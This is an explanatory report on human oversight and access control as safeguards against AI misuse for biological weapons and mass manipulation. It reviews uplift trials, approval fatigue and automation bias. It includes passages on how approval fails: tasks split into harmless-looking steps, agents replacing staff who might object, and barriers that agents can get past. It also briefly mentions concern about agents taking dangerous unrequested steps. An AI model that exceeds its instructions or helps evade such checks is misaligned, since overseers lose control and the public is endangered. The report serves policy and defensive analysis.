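# Human oversight and access control as safeguards against AI misuse for weapons development and mass manipulation

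## What are human oversight and access control, and where do they act?

Human oversight and access control are two safeguards against the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI). Human oversight assigns a person to approve, review or stop what an AI system does. Access control limits who may use a system and for what. Companies and governments use both for many purposes, most of them routine. The most serious include preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or manipulate a whole population.

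Most of the systems concerned are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions and write text, and increasingly they also work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps and operating other software. Biologists also use more specialised AI models called biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or whole genomes.

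### Three positions for the human

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve or review an AI system's action before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) tests for this by asking whether the system would still produce an output if the person were removed. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop. If it would, and the person can only step in to correct it, the usual term is "on the loop". A required signature puts the signer in the loop, even if they sign by routine, while a right of veto that lapses after a minute puts its holder on the loop. If the person fails to act because they are tired, absent or overwhelmed, the action is blocked in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

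Who the overseer is matters just as much. Under user-side approval, the person using the AI approves its actions, as when a coding agent asks its user before deleting a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this makes the user the overseer, and that users who face a stream of requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. At best, user-side approval protects a well-meaning user from the agent's mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to list four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: the power to change the outcome, knowledge of what the system is doing, self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone using an agent to do harm may meet the first three but lacks fitting intentions.

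In provider-side review, staff at the company that runs the model check how it is used. They cannot read every conversation, so a classifier (a program that sorts requests or answers into allowed and flagged) screens them first and often blocks the flagged ones automatically. Staff then examine flagged use, sometimes as a pattern over weeks. By then, users usually have the answers. Baum and Laux would class this as delayed correction because the reviewer can close an account or tighten a filter but cannot take back an answer. Provider-side review is a gate only where the company holds an answer until someone has cleared it.

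A supplier check happens outside the AI system. A company that makes DNA to order, or one that runs an automated laboratory for paying customers, examines the order and the customer before delivering the goods or doing the work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, DNA manufacturers compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is, where they work and what they want the material for. The check works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

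These positions can coexist. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) allows oversight to be shared among several people and organisations, and treats it as one layer of a larger system because it cannot address every risk.

### Access control and its dials

Access control also relies on human judgement, but people exercise it in advance, by setting limits on how a system will run. The Frontier Model Forum defines access control as governing who can use a model, which of its capabilities they can reach, and how the model may interact with outside systems, for example whether a chatbot may operate a biological design tool on the user's behalf. In practice, a company can adjust about five aspects of access.

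The most obvious way to control access is to check who the user is. A know-your-customer check verifies a customer's identity, affiliation and purpose, as a bank does before it opens an account. Biologists have gone through mild versions of these checks for years. To use GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, researchers provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms, and the rules for human genome data are much stricter, as Carter and Butchello (2026) describe in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Identity checks take honest users' time and reduce their privacy somewhat, and people can get past them with stolen identities.

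Location is a cruder basis for restricting access. A company can block users in countries under international sanctions to try to keep its models from governments suspected of running weapons programmes, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that sanctions lists often match actual threats poorly.

A company can also offer different versions of a model to different users. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its program for predicting protein structures, on the company's computers, but offers the full model for download only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Some developers release a new model to a small group first and give more people access as their controls prove effective. Others hold a model back from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit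 unknown security flaws in software, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

Access can be controlled more precisely by topic, so that everyone can use a model for most subjects but only some people can use it for a few. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic excludes protein design and other research biology from general access to its most capable model. Trusted access schemes give vetted users access that the public does not get. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises to expand its scheme for "qualified defenders".

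Finally, logging records who asked for what. It doesn't stop misuse by itself, but the other controls depend on it. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts banks' anti-money-laundering rules, argues for pairing logs with identity checks. A company that only checks identities will miss a customer who gradually drifts into misuse, while logs without identity checks may show the drift but not who is responsible.

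All five dials work only if the company still runs the model. Carter and Butchello distinguish hosted models, which users reach over a connection that the developer controls, from open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") are free to download. Anyone with the skill and the computers can run an open-weight model, change it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never take it back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) ranks access control as the most consequential model-level safeguard because monitoring and revocation work only on a model that the developer still controls.

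### From intention to weapon

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on the long pathway to a biological weapon. The attacker still has to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and can fail at any of these steps. OpenAI's 2024 experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, divided the pathway into similar stages, from ideation through acquisition and production to release. The pathway to a chemical or nuclear weapon is broadly the same, but the materials and suppliers differ.

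| Stage | What the person must do | Where a safeguard can act |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Settle on an aim and gather information | Access control; provider-side review |
| Design | Work out the agent or device on paper or by computer | Access control, including control of biological design tools; provider-side review |
| Materials | Obtain ingredients and equipment | Supplier check |
| Production and testing | Do the practical work and correct what fails | Provider-side review, if the person asks a model for help; supplier check, if an outside laboratory does the work |
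| Delivery | Bring the weapon to its target | Little beyond review of questions put to a model; mostly police, intelligence and public health |

The table has no separate row for user-side approval because an agent may stop to ask for permission at any stage where someone uses one, and the person it asks is the one planning the misuse.

Chan and colleagues describe the step from design to materials in biology as the point where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, and they consider it the natural place for a safeguard. People whose tests fail go back to the design and try again. Anyone who depends on a hosted model for that work has to return to it repeatedly, which gives the provider more than one chance to notice the misuse.

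An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. Its operators choose an audience and a message, produce the content and set up accounts, then spread the material and keep it in circulation. Access control and review by the model's provider can apply while the operators use a model to plan and write. After that, the platforms that carry the messages are the closest equivalent to a supplier.

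### Who might try, and what AI adds

How much these safeguards matter depends on who is attempting the misuse. A novice has the intent but no relevant training and almost nothing else that is needed. Companies watch this case closely. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's worry that its coming models would provide "novice uplift", meaning real help towards biological weapons for people with limited scientific knowledge.

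The trained individual has the education and perhaps a laboratory job, but works alone. Many people fit this description, and almost none of them attack anyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Insiders are harder to stop, because their legitimate jobs already satisfy the checks that would stop a stranger.

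An organised group can pool skills, money and premises. Even so, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, terrorists, apocalyptic sects and lone attackers have all repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success, because the work is intrinsically hard. A state programme, such as the enormous one the Soviet Union ran, has specialists, laboratories and secrecy, and may make what others would have to order.

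What AI adds to each of them is called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other means available. Suppose a hundred people try to mend a dripping tap with the help of a search engine, and sixty succeed. Another hundred also have a chatbot, and seventy-five succeed. The uplift is fifteen people in a hundred, but anyone who tested only the second group would credit the chatbot with all seventy-five. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison in its 2024 experiment, randomly assigning participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Some authors use the word more loosely. Chan and colleagues define uplift as AI's ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This definition leaves out the comparison with other means, which is needed to judge a safeguard.

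Uplift also differs between actors. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but the practical work still limits them. Groups can put the same information to operational use. States gain the least proportionally because they start from a high level, although a small improvement in a large programme may matter more in absolute terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes continuing disagreement over whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise.

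The other complication is dual use, which means that the same thing can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Carter and Butchello give the example of a program that estimates how deadly a newly emerged virus is and how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers want such a program, and so might someone hoping to make the virus worse. If both type the same request, a filter that considers only the wording must refuse both or serve both. This is the main argument for looking at who is asking.

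### What it means for a safeguard to work

A safeguard can prevent, delay, detect or deter an attack, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. A DNA manufacturer that refuses an order can prevent an attack if the customer cannot get the DNA elsewhere. Restrictions on the most capable model may only delay an attack. The Frontier Model Forum expects such measures to lose their effectiveness once other developers train equally capable models without them. Logs help detect attacks. Deterrence works by making attackers expect failure or punishment. Harvard's Belfer Center adds resilience, which means preparing a society so well that attackers lose confidence that an attack would succeed or spread.

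These aims can conflict. A malicious user who is flatly refused learns to try elsewhere, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this can make misuse harder to see. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists prevention, deterrence, detection and response as separate functions that a strategy has to connect. RAND's layered strategy of August 2026 spreads nine measures along the whole path for much the same reason.

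Asking whom one of these safeguards stops, and what alternatives it leaves them, is more useful than asking whether it works. Guerra thinks that safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state. A filter achieves a good deal if it turns away a novice who has no other source of help, but it only briefly delays one who can find the same help in a textbook or in a model that anyone can download.

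## How much does AI help someone trying to make a biological weapon?

Restricting a model can prevent at most the harm that its help to an attacker would have caused. Researchers have mostly measured this help, called uplift, by asking people to write plans or solve problems at a computer, and have rarely tested people on the laboratory work an attacker would have to complete.

### Novices at the bench

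*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using such models before learning which group they were in.

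The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

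| Measure | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Ratio of AI to internet (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, estimate from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimate from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

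AI access seemed to help people get started. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend. But the only statistically significant difference in success rates was for growing cells among participants who attended regularly, and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons.

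### What nine successes can rule out

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so chance matters a great deal. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead by six to five. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6, which would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%.

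The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed under these conditions, but only weak evidence against a doubling. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size 90% of the time. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. At the success rates that occurred, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

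The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They turned to this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, and its uncertainty interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. The most likely interpretation is that AI helps modestly. The tasks also covered less than an attacker would have to do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

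Outside experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had also expected more, guessing that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high. Nobody can check this judgement yet, but it implies that they do not expect the risk of disaster to rise in proportion to gains in the laboratory.

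### Problems and plans on paper

AI appears to help much more with tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The uncertainty interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

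The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used test, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test and novices with AI scored 28%. Recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, about twice what novices scored with AI's help.

Trials of attack planning have produced less consistent results. In 2024 RAND compared 15 teams, some with internet access alone and some with a language model as well, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The models were public versions from the summer of 2023 that refused some requests, so the result partly reflects their safeguards. OpenAI's experiment that year, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests.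 Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's 2025 trial was small too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten paid participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human uplift trial for any of the other six companies it assessed, although OpenAI had published its experiment the year before. Anthropic said in March 2025 that even the best plan from its earlier testing contained mistakes that would make it fail in practice.

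*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design that Amazon used. The researchers recruited people with a little relevant education, which for biology meant at least one college course but no completed degree. Some planned without a model on the first day and revised their plans with one on the second. Others planned only without a model, or only with one. This let the researchers separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

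Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological plans, meaning plans to spread radioactive material, and not for biological ones. Biological plans written with the model's help sometimes earned expert-level marks for the quality of their instructions, but high marks alone do not show uplift, because plans written without the model may have been nearly as good.

### Why high marks may not carry over

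The gap between AI's results on written tests and its results in the laboratory is hard to explain by weak models alone. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group in the laboratory trial had access to o3 but finished no more often than the internet group.

Part of the explanation is that specialists write the test questions, which therefore already contain the right terms and the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which detail matters and cannot easily recognise a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues found that heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells,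 and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows how to hold and move things.

Grading also makes plans look better than they are. A grader can give a plan 80% for getting four parts out of five right, but in a laboratory the fifth part may ruin the whole experiment. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI illustrates this with a seven-step project in which each step has a 50% chance of success. The chance that all seven work is less than 1%. Olvera concludes that help with a few steps leaves the overall odds extremely low.

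The arithmetic depends on allowing only one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each, the chance of completing all seven rises to about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who doesn't understand a mistake will probably repeat it. But a good adviser would help most in that situation, and a model that could reliably diagnose failures would make repeated attempts much more valuable. Evaluations therefore need to measure help with planning and help with troubleshooting separately.

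### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Much of the argument depends on the importance of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone who already knows how. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. If carrying them out is the hard part, a model that finds and explains them faster adds little, so a company would prevent little misuse by withholding it.

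Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer organisms.

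Most of those students had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so their success is weak evidence of what someone working alone could do. The laboratory trial is more informative and partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without any instruction or AI, although Hong and colleagues had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

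*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the trial and gives a different explanation for why so many participants failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to review the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. In that task, participants had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before doing the practical work.

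Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempts and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the practical part, and 12 of them (41%) did. Many participants had requested several candidates at once and then used the wrong ones. The original coding therefore suggested that 56 of the 60 had chosen correctly, and since only 12 completed the task, poor manual skill looked like the main problem.

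This makes hands-on skill look like a lower barrier than the headline result suggested. More people made a wrong choice that a better model could have corrected (31) than failed in the laboratory after choosing correctly (17). But most of the 29 who chose correctly still failed, and they may also have been the more careful workers, so the others might not have matched their 41% success rate even with perfect advice.

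Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants and that they answer badly worded questions better. They therefore expect that a new trial could show more uplift. But their evidence is about the models' advice, which a novice would still have to follow.

### The models have moved on

The trial's AI group began with o3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended. Just over a year later, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as the most capable model it has broadly deployed. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the most recent evidence comes largely from system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models.

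According to Anthropic's cards, how much AI helps depends on who uses it. Anthropic considers the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic is more worried about capable actors. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

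Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi considers it weaker than the Mythos models on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided some of the relevant training.

Most of the figures behind such judgements come from written work. In Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone. *Section 2*, a set of published notes on the model's system card, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors and users of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than users of Opus 4.6, which suggests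 that differences of about one error may be noise.

These are self-assessments, in which the company chooses the tasks, selects the participants, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. The company may want its product to look safe, or want to look responsible by announcing a danger. Laboratory trials run by outsiders would be a useful check, but the eight-week trial of 2025 was not published until February 2026, when the companies were already selling newer models. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to study both the benefits and the misuse of AI in biology. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so even this work will depend partly on the companies' money.

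The largest gap in the evidence is how much AI helps experienced biologists. They can ask better questions, recognise wrong answers and do the practical work, so they may benefit from a model before novices do. OpenAI's 2024 experiment gave weak evidence of this and Anthropic's recent system cards give stronger evidence, but both cover only written tasks. There appears to be no comparable laboratory trial of AI help for experienced biologists.

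The case for restricting the strongest models therefore rests more on precaution than on a measured effect. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is much weaker than having shown that the models do help. It can still justify light restrictions, given how many people a successful attack could kill, but restrictions that keep many legitimate researchers from useful tools need stronger evidence than the trials have provided so far.

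## Can a required human approval stop deliberate misuse?

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions seems less restrictive than withholding the system, because honest users keep the full model and only have to confirm what it does. Whether this stops deliberate misuse depends mainly on who the approver is, since someone who wants the harm will approve it. Even an honest approver can refuse only the actions they recognise as dangerous.

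### When the approver wants the harm

Requiring users to approve an agent's actions protects honest users from its mistakes, because they compare each action with what they want. Approval can also catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by ordering something nobody asked for. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* raises the concern that agents with broad research goals and weak oversight may take dangerous steps their supervisors did not request, but notes that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

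In deliberate misuse, the instruction itself is dangerous. If a user asks an agent for help with a weapon and the agent proposes a way to help, the user approves it because it is what they wanted. Training users better or making them read proposals more carefully doesn't help, because it only brings the agent's actions closer to the user's wishes.

Requiring users to approve each step could even make an attack more likely to succeed. A malicious user who reads each step before approving it may notice plausible but wrong answers, like those that models gave novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, and fix a plan that would otherwise have failed.

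Requiring approval gives a wavering user a moment to reconsider, but this benefit is probably small because of approval fatigue. It also leaves a record for investigators, but the record is useful only if someone other than the user keeps it and looks at it, and a company can log what its users do without asking them to approve anything.

Requiring a second signature helps only if the second signer does not also intend misuse. A terrorist group could supply as many willing signers as it needed. But a lone employee who wanted to misuse an ordinary laboratory would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, which is a real obstacle.

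### When honest approvers see only a part

People who would refuse to help with a weapon may still approve work that contributes to one if they don't know its purpose. The Soviet Union relied on this when it created an agency called Biopreparat in April 1974, two years after an international convention outlawed biological weapons. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people in research institutes, design offices and factories. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, describes its main purpose as hiding weapons work behind nominally civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. The defence ministry had previously done this work only in its own establishments, which continued to operate alongside Biopreparat with perhaps another 15,000 workers.

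Biopreparat's managers kept the work secret and divided it strictly, so most of the staff probably never learned its real purpose. An engineer approving a production tank or a clerk approving an order for laboratory supplies could do the job conscientiously and see nothing wrong, because a vaccine factory needs the same things. Some of the factories also made civilian products, which strengthened the cover story.

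The first significant intelligence about the programme's nature and extent did not reach the West until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Unlike most of his colleagues, he knew enough to describe the programme as a whole. Other senior people also knew what Biopreparat was for but carried on, so knowledge alone was not enough to stop the work.

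The same problem arises when a person approves an AI agent's work one step at a time. Agents divide large tasks into small steps, and many of the steps in a dangerous project can be harmless on their own and common in ordinary research. An approver who sees only one of these has no good reason to refuse it. AI may also weaken a safeguard that secret programmes cannot easily avoid, which is that their own staff might become suspicious, object or defect. Replacing some staff with agents leaves fewer people who might do so.

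Approvers would do better if they could see the whole sequence of requests and find out who the work is for. This would burden honest users, since companies and universities have good reasons to keep unfinished research confidential. The approval process would also fail if the approver just accepted the explanation offered. Biopreparat had respectable civilian answers to most questions about its purpose, so an approver would have needed some way to check them.

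### What an independent approver needs

Approval is most likely to stop misuse when the approver has no stake in the project and can refuse it. Staff at an AI company or the operator of an automated laboratory may be in this position. Even a formally independent reviewer may hesitate to refuse, however, if their manager wants to keep a large customer or their pay depends on approving work quickly.

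Independent approvers also need enough information to see what the project is for, the competence to understand it, and time to think. An approver who has to review 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to spot an obviously dangerous request but not to work out how several ordinary ones fit together.

Even an independent, expert reviewer cannot make up for missing information. After Pasechnik's defection, Western governments pressed the Soviet Union to admit outside inspectors, who visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991. Their hosts denied some things and evaded questions about others. The inspectors found production tanks that staff had cleaned and sterilised, and laboratories without their equipment. The hosts controlled what the inspectors could see, much as a user controls what an AI company learns about work the user does elsewhere.

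Finally, a refusal has to stop the work. It achieves little if the user can ask another supplier, or if an agent can reach the same tool without going through the approver. Software alone cannot be relied on to keep agents out. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, a RAND study by Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), found that barriers built into biological tools to block agents are ineffective against today's agents.

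A weakness in any one of these conditions limits what the others can achieve. Suppose, using invented figures, that an approver gets the revealing information about half of all dangerous projects, recognises the danger in 60% of those cases, and stops the work in 80% of the cases they recognise. The chance of stopping a dangerous project is then 24% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). Training that raised recognition to 90% would increase the chance to 36%, while providing complete information instead would increase it to 48%. If the approver wants the project to succeed, they would not stop it, and the chance would be zero regardless of the other two figures.

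### How well do honest overseers perform?

Experiments on human oversight mostly test whether honest people notice when an automated system gives them bad advice, which is easier than spotting a malicious project. The results therefore provide no evidence about malicious approvers, but they give some idea of how often a well-meaning one would fail.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), the best-known critique of oversight rules, draws on this research. It examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

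One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine its output less carefully. It leads people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission) and to fail to act when the system gives no warning (errors of omission). Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, even though they were not required to follow its advice.

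Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Urging people to be more sceptical of machines would not correct this, because people also have trouble telling which advice is wrong. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

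Errors of omission may matter more for misuse. A reviewer who relies on a classifier to flag dangerous requests has little reason to check those it doesn't flag, and a malicious user will try to make requests look ordinary.

#### Effort, workload and expertise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A company can reduce the effort of oversight by making a request as easy to refuse as to approve. Many systems make approval easier, because refusing means writing an explanation or dealing with an unhappy customer.

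The evidence that heavy workload causes automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reviews earlier work and finds that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Researchers have mostly linked automation bias to people handling several tasks at once, but have also observed it in people with only one, perhaps because the system's output was hard to verify. If so, giving approvers more time would help only when they have a practical way to check what they are approving.

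Expertise seems to help more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found none tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts did show automation bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

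A count like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and wrong AI answers can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Still, the pattern is a good reason to assign approval to specialists who are responsible for the outcome rather than to whoever is available. The benefit may be smaller for weapons misuse, because even expert biologists may never have seen a malicious project and so have no practice recognising one.

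How researchers measure automation bias also matters. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured it by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. This measure is simple, but it counts agreement with correct recommendations as bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then changed their mind because of the system's error.

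*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a design that can capture such changes. Participants from the United States Military Academy and the general public classified aircraft in ten scenarios, five fairly easy and five harder, both before and after receiving a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. They also varied how much testing and training the adviser was said to have had. This design can separate deference to machines from deference to advice in general. The distinction matters for approval because removing the AI will not make an approver safer if they trust any confident colleague.

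#### Do explanations help?

The studies Green reviews give little support to the idea, often suggested by policymakers, that an AI system should explain its recommendations so that the overseer can judge them. Explanations did not help people make better use of algorithmic predictions, and in some experiments they increased trust in wrong recommendations. In one case, explanations increased trust even though they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Showing people more of the algorithm's inner workings also made them worse at detecting its mistakes.

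*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* is more optimistic about explanations that concern fairness, but treating groups more equally is a different aim from noticing that a particular answer is wrong or dangerous. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of how people judge AI output, concludes that it is hard to help judges who know that a system is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Someone who approves research requests faces a more extreme version of this problem, since nearly every request is legitimate.

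Human approval may work better if approvers must give written reasons for granting a sensitive request. Green considers it promising to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and some experiments have found that this improves the decisions people and algorithms make together. He also calls for research on rules that require written reasons and a supervisor's consent before anyone overrides an algorithm. Such rules make it harder to disagree with the algorithm, whereas a safeguard against misuse should make it harder to approve a sensitive request.

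A required approval does little to stop deliberate misuse if the approver relies on the user's own account. A malicious user can supply a plausible purpose, and an AI model can help write it. The approver needs evidence from a source outside the user's control, such as confirmation from the institution where the user claims to work.

Green also criticizes oversight rules for creating a false sense of security. They let agencies adopt flawed systems and then blame the employee who was supposed to catch the errors. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a poor investigation, although he admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. An AI company could similarly point to an approval step as proof that its agent is safe, while leaving the approval to the user.

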